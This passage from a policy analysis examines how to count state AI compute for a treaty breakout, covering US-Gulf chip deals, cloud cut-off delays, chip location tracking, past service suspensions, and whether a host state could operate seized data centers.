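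Nearly all of these conditions are meant to keep chips and computing power out of Chinese hands. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in May 2025 that visiting a data center and counting the server racks was enough to confirm that the chips hadn't left. That count wouldn't reveal an Emirati breakout, because the racks would stay where they were. The November 2026 rule on rentals wouldn't help either, because it restricts Chinese customers and not Emirati ones.

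Chavez expected the licences to contain firmer terms, including detailed logs and a right for American officials to inspect. Those terms would help to detect a breakout, but they may not still apply to chips G42 has bought since July 2026, because the new rule lists no security measures for them. The rule does require approved recipients and users, and it leaves BIS's separate restrictions on dangerous end uses in force. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the Emirates, who can ask to see a site but couldn't hold it against local police.

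Microsoft's arrangement is the most developed. The company runs its Azure cloud inside G42's buildings, in a sealed-off area with its own access rules, and a joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to review compliance. Chavez notes that the assurance agreement seems to cover only the systems Microsoft operates, and that Stargate UAE had no equivalent when the study appeared. The agreement remains unpublished, so the public knows about its safeguards mainly from Microsoft and press reports.

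### Who controls the Gulf's data centers

American critics of the Gulf deals often count by territory without saying so. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led White House policy on chip exports under President Biden, wrote after the July rule that the Emirates would become the first real competitor to the United States and its hyperscalers. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) quotes this remark, which treats the Abu Dhabi campus as Emirati even though American companies are to run much of it. Freifeld's report similarly says that the Gulf could become a third centre of power in AI.

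McGuire and most other critics worry more about China than about an Emirati breakout. G42 used Huawei equipment but began removing it to satisfy Washington. Hawkins and colleagues at Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would break completely with its Chinese partners. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, wanted verifiable safeguards before any deal went ahead. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July decision corrupt because of Emirati investments in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. She also wanted Lutnick to testify about the security risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

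None of this shows that the Emirates would seize an American-run data center, but it affects the count indirectly. An official who doubts that G42 would keep its promises about Chinese customers has little reason to trust its other promises, and will want to assume that the Emirati government can use the chips in Abu Dhabi.

Defenders of the deals focus on who would run the machines. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) expected American hyperscalers, or firms closely linked to them such as G42, to operate most of the compute, with much of the remainder serving American companies. They thought that fears about chips leaking to China were overblown and that the agreements would tie both Gulf states more closely to American hardware and software. American forces also have bases in the Emirates, which complicates the assumption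 that only the host's soldiers would be near the building.

Their argument is convincing for Microsoft's sites and weaker for G42's. Counting G42 on the American side because of its partnerships assumes that it would stay loyal in a breakout, when that loyalty would be tested. Patel and colleagues themselves describe G42 as by far the largest force in the Emirati data center market. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says the July rule will strengthen AI security, but Core42 is one of the companies that benefit from the rule.

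American officials seem to have been aware of the difference. Middle East Eye's *Microsoft receives licence to export thousands of AI chips to UAE* reports that some of them preferred data centers that American companies build and manage because they did not want Gulf states to have unrestricted access to the technology. That preference implies that American operation provides some safeguard, and that location alone gives the host some power. Chavez calls the result "hybrid" sovereignty, in which Gulf governments pay for and house the infrastructure while American firms control much of what runs on it.

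The two sides partly describe different situations. Normally, Oracle decides who logs in to its machines in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati government has no say beyond its laws and contracts. Once the government is willing to send soldiers, its control of the site matters more, and Oracle's control depends on what it can do remotely. A breakout estimate concerns the second situation, so it should give the territorial count more weight than a survey of the cloud market should.

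### What the choice does to the Emirati total

Under the reported split, counting all the chips on the state's territory gives a total five times as large as counting only those that are locally owned. The table applies both counts to one year of the reported quota and to the licences whose size is public. It uses the earlier example of a 5×10^26-operation run at 40% utilisation.

| Chips counted | H100-equivalents | Time for the example run |
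|---|---|---|
| One year of the reported quota, all 500,000 chips | 1.25 million | 12 days |
| G42's fifth of that quota | 250,000 | 59 days |
| Microsoft's and G42's published licences together | About 113,000 | 129 days |
| G42's published licence alone | 87,500 | 167 days |

The licences with a published size give a territorial total only 1.3 times the local one. The factor of five comes from a draft that two news agencies described in May 2025, and the July rule has since let both G42 and the American companies buy as many chips as they can get. The real ratio now depends on what each buyer has bought, which neither government publishes.

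Even the local share is subject to American conditions, and G42's freedom to buy more chips without a licence may end in April 2027. A count that excluded every chip under such conditions would have shown almost no Emirati computing power before July 2026. Since then the Emirati armed forces have been able to buy their own chips, with no expiry date and no requirement for an American operator. If they have built a cluster, it belongs in the Emirati total under any counting method, and it would be the hardest for Washington to reach.

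The gap could become very large if the campus reaches its full size. Il Foglio gives its eventual capacity as 2.5 million processors, at two kilowatts each. If all were Blackwells, they would equal 6.25 million H100s, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese developers can use at home and abroad. A territorial count would then rank the Emirates far above China, which seems wrong because the Emirates need American permission to get new chips. The Embassy expects only the first 500 megawatts in 2026, enough for about 250,000 Blackwells at the same power per chip.

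A takeover would also be impossible to hide. The Commerce Department wants the campus to serve customers across a region with nearly half the world's population. If the Emirati government diverted those machines to a forbidden training run, businesses in dozens of countries would lose service. Hosted compute, like rented compute, therefore counts for more in an open breakout than in a secret one.

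### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi deals divide control more sharply. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, has two large projects with American partners. Amazon is to run the cloud systems in the first, an "AI Zone" worth more than $5 billion. The second is a set of Nvidia-powered data centers that Humain is to own and operate entirely, and that Saudi officials describe as a sovereign asset for training national models.

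A territorial count treats the Nvidia centers and the Amazon zone alike. An ownership count includes the Nvidia centers and would probably leave out the Amazon zone, although Chavez could not establish who owns the zone's buildings. The Nvidia centers start with 18,000 GB300s, equal to about 45,000 H100s, and would need 325 days to complete the example run with them. With all 35,000 GB300s in its November 2025 approval, Humain could finish in 167 days, as could G42, which received the same approval.

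Saudi Arabia had fewer public safeguards than the Emirates when Chavez compared them in October 2025. It had no published agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42, and there was no framework between the US and Saudi governments, though the Commerce Department was referring to a US-Saudi AI partnership by November. But Saudi Arabia did not receive the exemption that BIS gave the Emirates in July 2026. Morgan Lewis expects that rule to become the template for other Gulf partners. If it does, Humain could be in G42's current position, but with more experience of running its chips without an American company on site.

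### Compute that the state uses elsewhere

A territorial count leaves out the compute that a state's developers use abroad. For China, this means the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent. The Emirates' foreign compute is less usual because it includes data centers that G42 runs in the United States. Patel and colleagues describe a 10-megawatt site in Texas and a 70-megawatt campus in New York State that could pass 200 megawatts in 2026. At two kilowatts a chip, the two sites' original 80 megawatts could power 40,000 Blackwells, more than G42's November 2025 approval allowed it to import into the Emirates. G42 also lists sites in France, California and Minnesota.

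This foreign stock may grow along with the domestic one. Freifeld's sources said that G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the Emirates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) says that the Emirates have reaffirmed a commitment to matching investments in American AI infrastructure. An ownership count would add all the chips in those American facilities to the Emirati total. Leaving them out of a breakout estimate is sensible, since American police could reach a data center in New York as quickly as Emirati police could reach one in Abu Dhabi.

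The same reasoning is inconclusive for chips in a third country. Neither Chinese nor American police can reach a cluster that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, and Malaysia might be slow to act against either side. A territorial count credits those chips to Malaysia, whose government may have no plans for them.

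## How quickly and how surely a supplier can cut off access

Analysts who leave foreign-controlled chips out of a state's total assume that the supplier government would cut off access almost at once, while those who count them in full assume that it would act too late or not at all. The assumed cut-off lag is the first real difference between the methods of counting.

The lag has three steps. Somebody has to notice the breakout, a government or company has to decide to end access, and the operator's engineers have to carry out the decision. In the earlier example of a state with 60,000 chips of its own and 40,000 rented ones, every three days of lag shorten the training run by two days. Suppose noticing takes 45 days, deciding takes 20 and carrying out the decision takes 3. The state then loses the rented chips on day 68 and finishes around day 198, rather than on day 244 without them. If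 the state announces its breakout and the other two steps take eight days together, it finishes on day 238. These lags are invented, but closing the accounts has probably been the shortest step in most real cases too.

### Noticing a breakout

Rivals don't need to detect a breakout if the state openly leaves the agreement. But when a state breaks out secretly using rented chips, the cloud company may be the first outsider with a chance to notice that something is wrong.

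A supplier knows the name on the account, how the customer pays and which internet addresses the customer logs in from, but a determined customer can falsify all of these. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that anonymous shell companies can hide an account's real owner and that private networks can disguise a user's location. A customer can also split a large training run across several clusters so that no single operator sees its full size, though this would make the training slower and harder to manage.

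The operator can tell a good deal about the work from outside. Chips training a model usually stay busy day and night for weeks and save a copy of the model at regular intervals. Chips serving users are busier in the day than at night. The difference is smaller when developers train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and learns from the results, because much of this training consists of running the model. Even when the signs of training are clear, the operator can't tell from them whether an agreement forbids the model.

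An operator could instead set an alarm based on the amount of computing, since the number of chips times their peak speed and running time gives an upper limit on training compute. In the example, the operator sees only the 40,000 rented chips. At peak speed, they would need seven hours to complete 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty described earlier. An alarm at that level would go off every day for any customer of that size, including one that only ran a chatbot. An alarm at 5×10^26 operations would not go off until day 146, when the state's 100,000 chips finish the run. A useful alarm therefore requires some information about what the customer is doing.

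Cloud companies mostly choose not to collect that information. According to Tan, they have the technical ability to monitor customers' workloads but generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud since 2022. Microsoft then examined its own business records and found support for parts of the story, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It said it had not looked at the customer's data. Microsoft had held these records throughout, but acted on them only after the newspaper investigation, about three years after the storage began.

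#### What identity checks would add

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to check customers' identities and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. An operator would learn little about ByteDance from the identity checks, because the company's identity is already known and training large models is part of its ordinary business.

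They might help more with the last step of the lag, because an operator without a reliable list of its Chinese customers would spend the first days or weeks after a president's order making one.

Someone also has to check that customers comply. Tan cites reviews by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, finding that BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware. Cloud companies would do most of the checking. Tan suggests that they start with strict checks on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and audit any customer who uses more than a set amount of compute.

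American intelligence agencies can also use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because the American government has more legal and practical ability to gather intelligence inside the United States. The rented chips that matter most to China's total are therefore among the harder ones for American agencies to watch.

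#### From suspicion to proof

A supplier can notice something odd much sooner than it can establish what it means. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling chips to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that inspections of Megaspeed's data centers had raised concerns, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). The inspectors felt that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Eighteen months after Nvidia stopped the sales, Huang accepted that people were smuggling its chips into China but said he still believed Megaspeed had not done so.

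When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed on a suspicion, it lost that customer's future orders, but Megaspeed's existing chips kept working. An official who wanted to shut off chips already running for a large Chinese company would probably need better evidence than a few boxes that inspectors could not open.

### Carrying out the decision

The operator can end access fastest by closing the customer's account. It cancels the customer's passwords and digital keys and stops the customer's programs, which should take minutes in a cluster that the operator manages itself. Some large customers rent whole halls of machines and install their own software, so the operator might have to disconnect the network or the power, but it could do this within a day. The state would keep whatever its developers had already copied to computers at home.

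Companies rarely cut off a large customer without a legal reason, so the next fastest means is a government order to the operator. An emergency sanctions order can bind an American company as soon as it is issued, but governments usually give businesses time to comply. The American ban on supplying certain business software to Russia, issued in June 2024, took effect three months later. A president facing a breakout would have an obvious reason to skip this period, and could do so.

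The American government would need longer to cut off access through foreign operators. Oracle, an American company, runs the largest known cluster serving a Chinese company, in Johor, but Tencent's Japanese supplier and the Indonesian company that serves INF Tech are outside direct American authority. The American government could threaten them with sanctions or ask the Japanese and Indonesian governments to order them to cut off access. Japan might agree within days if it shared the American view of the danger. Indonesia might want to see the evidence first, and could decide that the dispute did not concern it.

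Withdrawing export licences is slower still, because it stops deliveries but leaves installed chips running. BIS's November 2026 rule adds pressure on existing rentals, but gives operators 90 days to obtain a licence. The example run takes 146 days with all 100,000 chips, so the state would finish before a similar 90-day deadline if noticing the breakout and deciding to act took more than 56 days.

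The slowest way to cut off access is to end software updates, technical support and repairs. Installed chips would keep working at first, and the effect would build up over months or years. This method matters mainly where the supplier has no account to close, as in Chinese data centers with American chips or those G42 runs for itself in Abu Dhabi. At the Emirati sites run by Microsoft or Oracle, the operator could lock users out remotely, unless the host government had taken over the machines first.

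A single figure for the cut-off lag would hide large differences among the chips counted in one state's total. Chips that Oracle runs in Malaysia could stop within a day of an American order, while chips that G42 runs under American conditions might keep working long enough to finish a training run.

### Location checks and remote disabling

Chip makers could in principle speed up this process by building controls into the chips. The two kinds under discussion are location checks, which tell the manufacturer or a government where a chip is, and remote disabling, which makes the chip stop working.

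Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for location checks, in 2025. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions from Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The neoclouds' records will be available for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the programme as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

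The tool relies partly on communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Someone who has moved the chip can delay its reply further but can't make the signal travel faster. This makes it difficult to pass off a chip in Shanghai as one in Malaysia, provided the chip's identity can also be verified.

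Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The new requirement should increase this share. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also promoted the tool as a way for customers to monitor the health of their machines. A customer who runs the software can presumably stop running it. The loss of data would be a warning, but a government would still have to find out whether it meant a breakout or a technical fault.

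A location check is better suited to catching smugglers than a state that misuses rented chips. If a Chinese company trained a forbidden model on rented chips in Johor, the chips would stay in Johor throughout the run and pass every check. Chips in a seized campus in Abu Dhabi would also pass.

#### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes three possible methods: inspections of data centers, statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves. Under the strictest version, a chip would have to signal its location when it came online, but none of the three methods would turn a chip off.

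The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately disagreed: "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about Foster's account. Nvidia had earlier refused to say whether its Fleet Intelligence tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The company has since presented the tool as a way to combat smuggling, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

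The bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that it was one of three chip measures that senators might add to the annual defence authorization bill. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. A measure that senators add now would still have to survive a Senate vote and negotiations with the House.

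#### Chips that a supplier could turn off

Nvidia has rejected remote disabling much more firmly than location checks. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no "kill switches" and should not have them. He argued that a switch built into every chip would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to attack, and that customers should decide for themselves whether to install monitoring software. The statement came days after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to deny having such a switch, but the security argument is serious, because an attacker who found the switch could stop American data centers as well as Chinese ones.

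The measures Nvidia announced in November 2026 concern where its chips are and who may use them. Supporting those measures doesn't commit the company to making chips it could turn off.

A less drastic design would use licences that expire. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that hold a digital certificate, which a regulator would have to renew periodically. Without a valid certificate the chip would slow down or stop, so the supplier would not have to reach it during a crisis. If certificates lasted 30 days and expired on evenly spread dates, half would lapse within 15 days of a decision to end renewals and all of them within 30.

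Licences of this kind would help most with hosted compute. An Emirati government that seized a data center could keep the operator's staff from locking it out, but it couldn't issue valid certificates without the regulator's secret key, so it would have to break the chip's protections. The design wouldn't affect chips already installed, and buyers who knew about it might turn to Chinese suppliers. Until manufacturers sell chips with this design in large numbers, analysts have no reason to assume a shorter cut-off lag because of it.

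### Past cut-offs

Governments and cloud companies have cut off access to computing services several times since 2022. None involved a state in the middle of a large training run, so these cases are better evidence of how institutions behave than of how a breakout would end.

| Case | Who ordered it | Notice | Time to effect | What the customer lost | Was it reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western cloud companies in Russia, from 2022 | The companies themselves, later the EU and the US | About three months under the later bans | About two weeks after the invasion for new sales, two years or more for business software already in use | New accounts, later business software | No general reversal |
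| The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email, 2025 | The US government, through sanctions on the prosecutor | Unclear | At most three months after the sanctions | One official's email account | None reported |
| Nayara Energy in India, July 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Four days after the sanctions | Email, messaging and company data | Yes, after about eight days |
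| An Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Microsoft | None reported | Seven weeks after the first press report | Some cloud storage and AI services | None reported |
| Large rentals to Chinese companies, November 2026 | BIS | 90 days | February 2027 at the earliest | Rented chips, if the operator gets no licence | Not yet in effect for existing rentals |

The Russian case is the largest and one of the slowest. Within about two weeks of the invasion in February 2022, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had stopped selling cloud services to new Russian customers, but many existing customers kept their accounts. In December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of certain business software and gave companies until 20 March 2024 to stop. Microsoft then told Russian corporate customers that they would lose a range of products. A Russian company that already used those products therefore had about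 two years to find replacements. Dating the cut-off to the first announcements in March 2022 would greatly understate the delay, because those announcements mostly concerned new business.

The case of the International Criminal Court is less clear. President Trump authorised sanctions on the court in February 2025, and the Treasury listed its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, that month. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. It did not explain publicly who closed the account. Whoever did, the American sanctions ended Khan's access and left the rest of the court online.

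Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49%, lost access much faster. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services on 22 July, though neither Indian nor American law required this. Nayara complained to the Delhi High Court that it had paid for its licences in full, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. The case is good evidence that a cautious company can cut off a customer within days of sanctions, even without a direct order from its own government, and that a customer in a large market can get the decision reversed. A state that lost its rented chips for eight days midway through the example run would finish only about three days late.

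Microsoft had more control over the timing in the Israeli case. It opened a review in August 2025, after the press reports, and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some services for a unit of the defence ministry. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the first story. The press reports thus gave the unit several weeks to prepare. If a state's breakout led to leaks or diplomatic protests, the state would have the same chance to copy its partly trained model home.

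Only the remaining case involves AI chips on a large scale, but it is unfinished, and BIS may still license some of the rentals.

Microsoft is involved in four of the five cases, so the table largely shows how one company behaves. It also includes only cases that became news, and a company that keeps serving a customer attracts little attention. Most of the cases concerned email and office software. Losing those disrupts a customer's work immediately, whereas a developer who loses rented chips can continue more slowly on other chips.

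The delays mostly came from politics, law and caution. Nayara's case was the only one in which a company acted within days of the event that prompted it. A breakout would be far more serious than any event in the table, which should make governments act faster. But China could do much more to punish a cut-off than Nayara or the International Criminal Court could.

### Why a government might hold back

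In the United States, the decision would probably rest with the White House. BIS administers export controls, but when it announced its November rule, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule (BIS 2026). A president who had already decided to act could issue an emergency order quickly, but it is less certain how long officials would argue beforehand about whether to issue one.

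#### Lost revenue

Lost revenue is probably the weakest reason to delay a cutoff. At the price in Tencent's cancelled lease with Oracle, a million rented chips would bring in very roughly $14 billion a year. That revenue would be spread among many operators, and customers worldwide spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on cloud services. The American government could accept the loss or compensate the companies.

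Losing a Chinese customer could put an individual operator out of business. Nscale once earned 73% of its revenue from one ByteDance subsidiary. A company in that position would want a binding order before cutting the customer off, and might ask a court or its own government for more time. Operators that depend on one Chinese customer are therefore likely to take longer to cut off access than hyperscalers.

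#### Retaliation

China has shown that it can answer American export controls with damaging restrictions of its own. When the United States extended its controls in 2025 to companies majority-owned by restricted Chinese firms, China responded with sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets and many other products. China was also responding to American tariffs. Both governments then suspended their measures in a one-year truce. In May 2026, Tan described the truce as a tactical pause and noted that China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American weapons makers depend.

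This episode is stronger evidence of hesitation than anything in the table, because the American government withdrew a restriction it had already adopted, about six weeks after announcing it. However, that dispute was about trade and ordinary chip sales. If American officials believed that China was a few months from a decisive lead in AI, a shortage of magnets would look like a smaller problem, especially as manufacturers usually hold some stock. The threat of a shortage would deter them more while they were still unsure whether a breakout was happening.

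The Emirates have no comparable hold on American industry, but the American government would have other reasons to hesitate before cutting off access, including its military bases there and Emirati investments in American data centers. Officials who had spent years presenting the Emirates as a trusted partner might also be slow to believe that a breakout had begun.

#### Allies and host countries

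Most of the chips that Chinese companies are known to rent are in countries outside the dispute. Those countries would lose revenue if access were cut off, and their governments may object to American orders about data centers on their soil. President Biden's chip controls caused friction with both adversaries and allies, and Tan expects any extension of American controls to cloud services to add to it.

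Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, has already complained to Martin that the November rule risked "vilifying an entire region". He supports safeguards against smuggling, but says that customers who have passed every check now face more. Malaysia's government would have more reason to cooperate in a real breakout than in routine enforcement. But it would have to choose between two of its largest trading partners, and a training run might finish before it decided.

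Allies would also watch how the American government used its power over cloud companies. The report about the prosecutor's email alarmed European governments that rely on American software. Cutting off a forbidden training run would be easier to defend to them than cutting off a court, but it would still remind them that an American president could cut them off too.

#### Challenges in court

In April 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would "promptly and vigorously" contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, including in court. The promise doesn't extend to Chinese customers or to data centers in the Gulf. It matters for a breakout estimate for a European state. It may also matter for chips in Europe that a Chinese company rents, if Microsoft counted closing one customer's account as suspending operations.

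A lawsuit would delay a cut-off only if a judge suspended the order. Two federal judges did this in September 2020, when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on the Chinese apps WeChat and TikTok shortly before the restrictions were due to take effect. Trump had used the emergency powers that a president would probably use for a cut-off, but his orders allowed 45 days' notice, so users and companies had time to prepare their cases. An order to cut off a breakout project could take effect at once, closing its accounts before any hearing. A judge would also be less likely to block an order against a secret weapons-like project than one against an app that millions of Americans used to talk to one another.

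#### A lever to pull once

Tan's broadest argument for restraint is that the American government can cut off cloud access "only once". While Chinese companies rely on rented chips, the government can threaten to end access if China's AI development becomes more dangerous. If it acts early, it gains a little and loses that threat, because the companies will turn to other suppliers and China will work harder to make its own chips. The government also loses one way to see what Chinese developers are doing.

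In a confirmed breakout, this argument favours cutting off access at once, because this is the emergency the government was saving the threat for. If the evidence is uncertain, officials would have good reason to wait for better intelligence while the training run continued, because acting on a false alarm would use up the threat without stopping a breakout. The argument therefore supports a short decision time after an open breakout and a long one after a suspected secret breakout.

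"Only once" also understates what operators can do. They can close one company's accounts and leave the rest open, and they can restore service, as Microsoft did for Nayara within days. But a government can't easily restore the customer's willingness to depend on those services, and even a partial cut-off would warn every other Chinese company to prepare to lose access too.

The November 2026 rule has already reduced what a later cutoff could achieve, because an order to a foreign cloud company would not affect any training that Chinese companies move home in response to the rule.

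## Whether a host state could keep seized data centers running

A cut-off ends a state's use of chips in another country, but a host state could send soldiers into a data center on its own soil and have its own engineers restart the machines. Analysts who count computing power by territory assume this would work, while those who count by ownership assume it would fail. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raises the possibility that Gulf states would try to take control of the chips if AI became important enough to them.

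No government is known to have seized a large AI data center, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from engineers' accounts of large training runs and from Russia's seizure of leased aircraft in 2022.

### What seized chips need

| Need | When training stops without it | Who controls it after a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | At once, or when the backup generators run out of fuel | The host, through the local grid |
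| Cooling | Within minutes | The host, if the building's staff stay |
| Administrator credentials | At once, until engineers reset the machines | The foreign operator |
| Cluster software | At once, until engineers install a replacement, perhaps within weeks | The operator, though much of it is free to download |
| Skilled staff | Within days or weeks, as unsolved faults accumulate | Whoever can persuade or force the engineers to work |
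| Network inside the site | At once if the operator locks the switches, after years from wear | The host has the equipment, the operator its settings |
| Spare parts | After years | The manufacturers, apart from any stock on site |
| Working chips | At once if a lock takes effect, after years from wear | The host, unless the supplier can disable them |

The host's control is firmest over electricity and cooling. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that losing transformers, generators or cooling systems can take a large cluster offline. However, an Emirati government would be guarding this equipment. Running it still takes some skill, because power draw can change by tens of megawatts in an instant when tens of thousands of chips pause together to save a copy of the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that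 these changes stretched the limits of the grid when Meta trained its language model Llama 3.

#### Credentials and locks

The operator would hold the credentials at American-run sites. It could cancel every password within hours of a seizure and delete the keys to its encrypted data.

Passwords protect the software and data on a server better than they protect the server itself. People with physical possession of ordinary machines can usually erase them and install new software. The host would lose the operator's data and settings, but the host's own developers would bring their code and training data. Resetting thousands of servers, storage systems and network switches would probably take weeks, though there is no public test of how long it would take.

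The expiring chip licences described earlier would be a much bigger obstacle, because erasing a server would not renew them. The host state might need months to bypass them, or might fail altogether, but only future hardware would have them.

The host might also find model weights, which could be more useful to it than the chips. Brookings lists weights among the valuable assets in advanced AI data centers. A state that obtained the weights of a finished American model might not need a training run, and an estimate based on compute would miss this. Encryption should protect the weights if the operator destroys the keys in time.

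#### Software and staff

Most large training runs are synchronous, which means that the whole run stops when one chip fails. The developers then restart it from the last saved copy. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that at Meta, a run with 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes, and an ordinary restart takes up to 10 minutes. If a restart takes the full 10 minutes, the run makes progress for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time.

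Meta addressed this by dividing the chips into groups of several thousand that each train a copy of the model on different data. If a chip fails, only its group drops out, and the others continue while it recovers. This reduced the pause to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%. A host without such software would need about 1.8 times as long for the same run. If the 146 days in the earlier example assume the better software, the run would take about 265 days without it.

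The host could avoid much of this penalty. Meta lost only 3% to 5% of its chips' time to ordinary restarts when running about 32,000 chips, so several smaller runs would waste less chip time than one very large one. A capable team could also copy Meta's published design, though perhaps not in the first weeks after a seizure.

Skilled staff make a similar difference. When Meta trained an older model, OPT-175B, on 992 chips, it had to restart training more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Per chip, that is about three times as many interruptions as Llama 3 had, even though Llama 3 used a much larger cluster. During the 54 days of Llama 3's training that Meta describes, automated systems handled nearly all the failures, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes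 how the developers of a language model called BlueLM reduced daily hardware failures on a new cluster from 2% to 0.1% by addressing recurring faults and removing bad machines. A host that erased the operator's systems would lose much of this accumulated tuning.

Some faults still need experts. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and individual investigations took several hours to several days. A faulty server can also produce wrong results without raising an alarm. Emirati police could force the operator's engineers to come to work, but an unwilling engineer could leave such a server in the cluster, and the developers might not notice until the model's quality suffered. The Emirates would depend less on forced labour than most hosts because G42 already runs its own clusters.

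The network inside the site should last well once engineers have set it up again. At the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. At that rate, a five-month run would lose about 0.3% of them. The site's internet connection matters less, because a cluster can keep training without it once the data are on site.

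### How quickly the chips wear out

Llama 3 provides the best-known figures on chip failures. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. It attributed 148 to faulty processors and 72 to the high-speed memory attached to them, for a total of 220:

**220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% a year**

Meta's table attributes 148 of 419 interruptions to faulty processors but gives their share as 30.1% rather than 35%. The table's counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably wrong. If 30.1% were right, there would have been 126 such faults, and the annual rate would be 8%.

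Newer figures from Meta are lower. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 chips. Memory and processor faults caused 205 of the 678 interruptions they list. With eight chips to a server, that implies an annual rate of about 3% per chip for these faults. The researchers attribute the fall in processor faults to work on specific kinds of failure and to aggressive removal of faulty chips, so a less experienced host might do worse.

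*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Vendors would presumably refuse to repair hardware at a seized site.

The table applies these rates to the example run on 100,000 H100s, which would take 146 days without failures. The calculation counts every fault as the permanent loss of a chip and gives the host no spares. Both assumptions are pessimistic, since a restart or minor repair fixes many faults.

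| Source of the failure rate | Rate | Chips lost by the end of the run | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, newer fleet data | About 3% a year | About 1% | 1 day |
| Meta, Llama 3 | About 9% a year | About 4% | 3 days |
| IBM, lower figure | 2% a month | About 10% | 8 days |
| IBM, higher figure | 5% a month | About 25% | 22 days |

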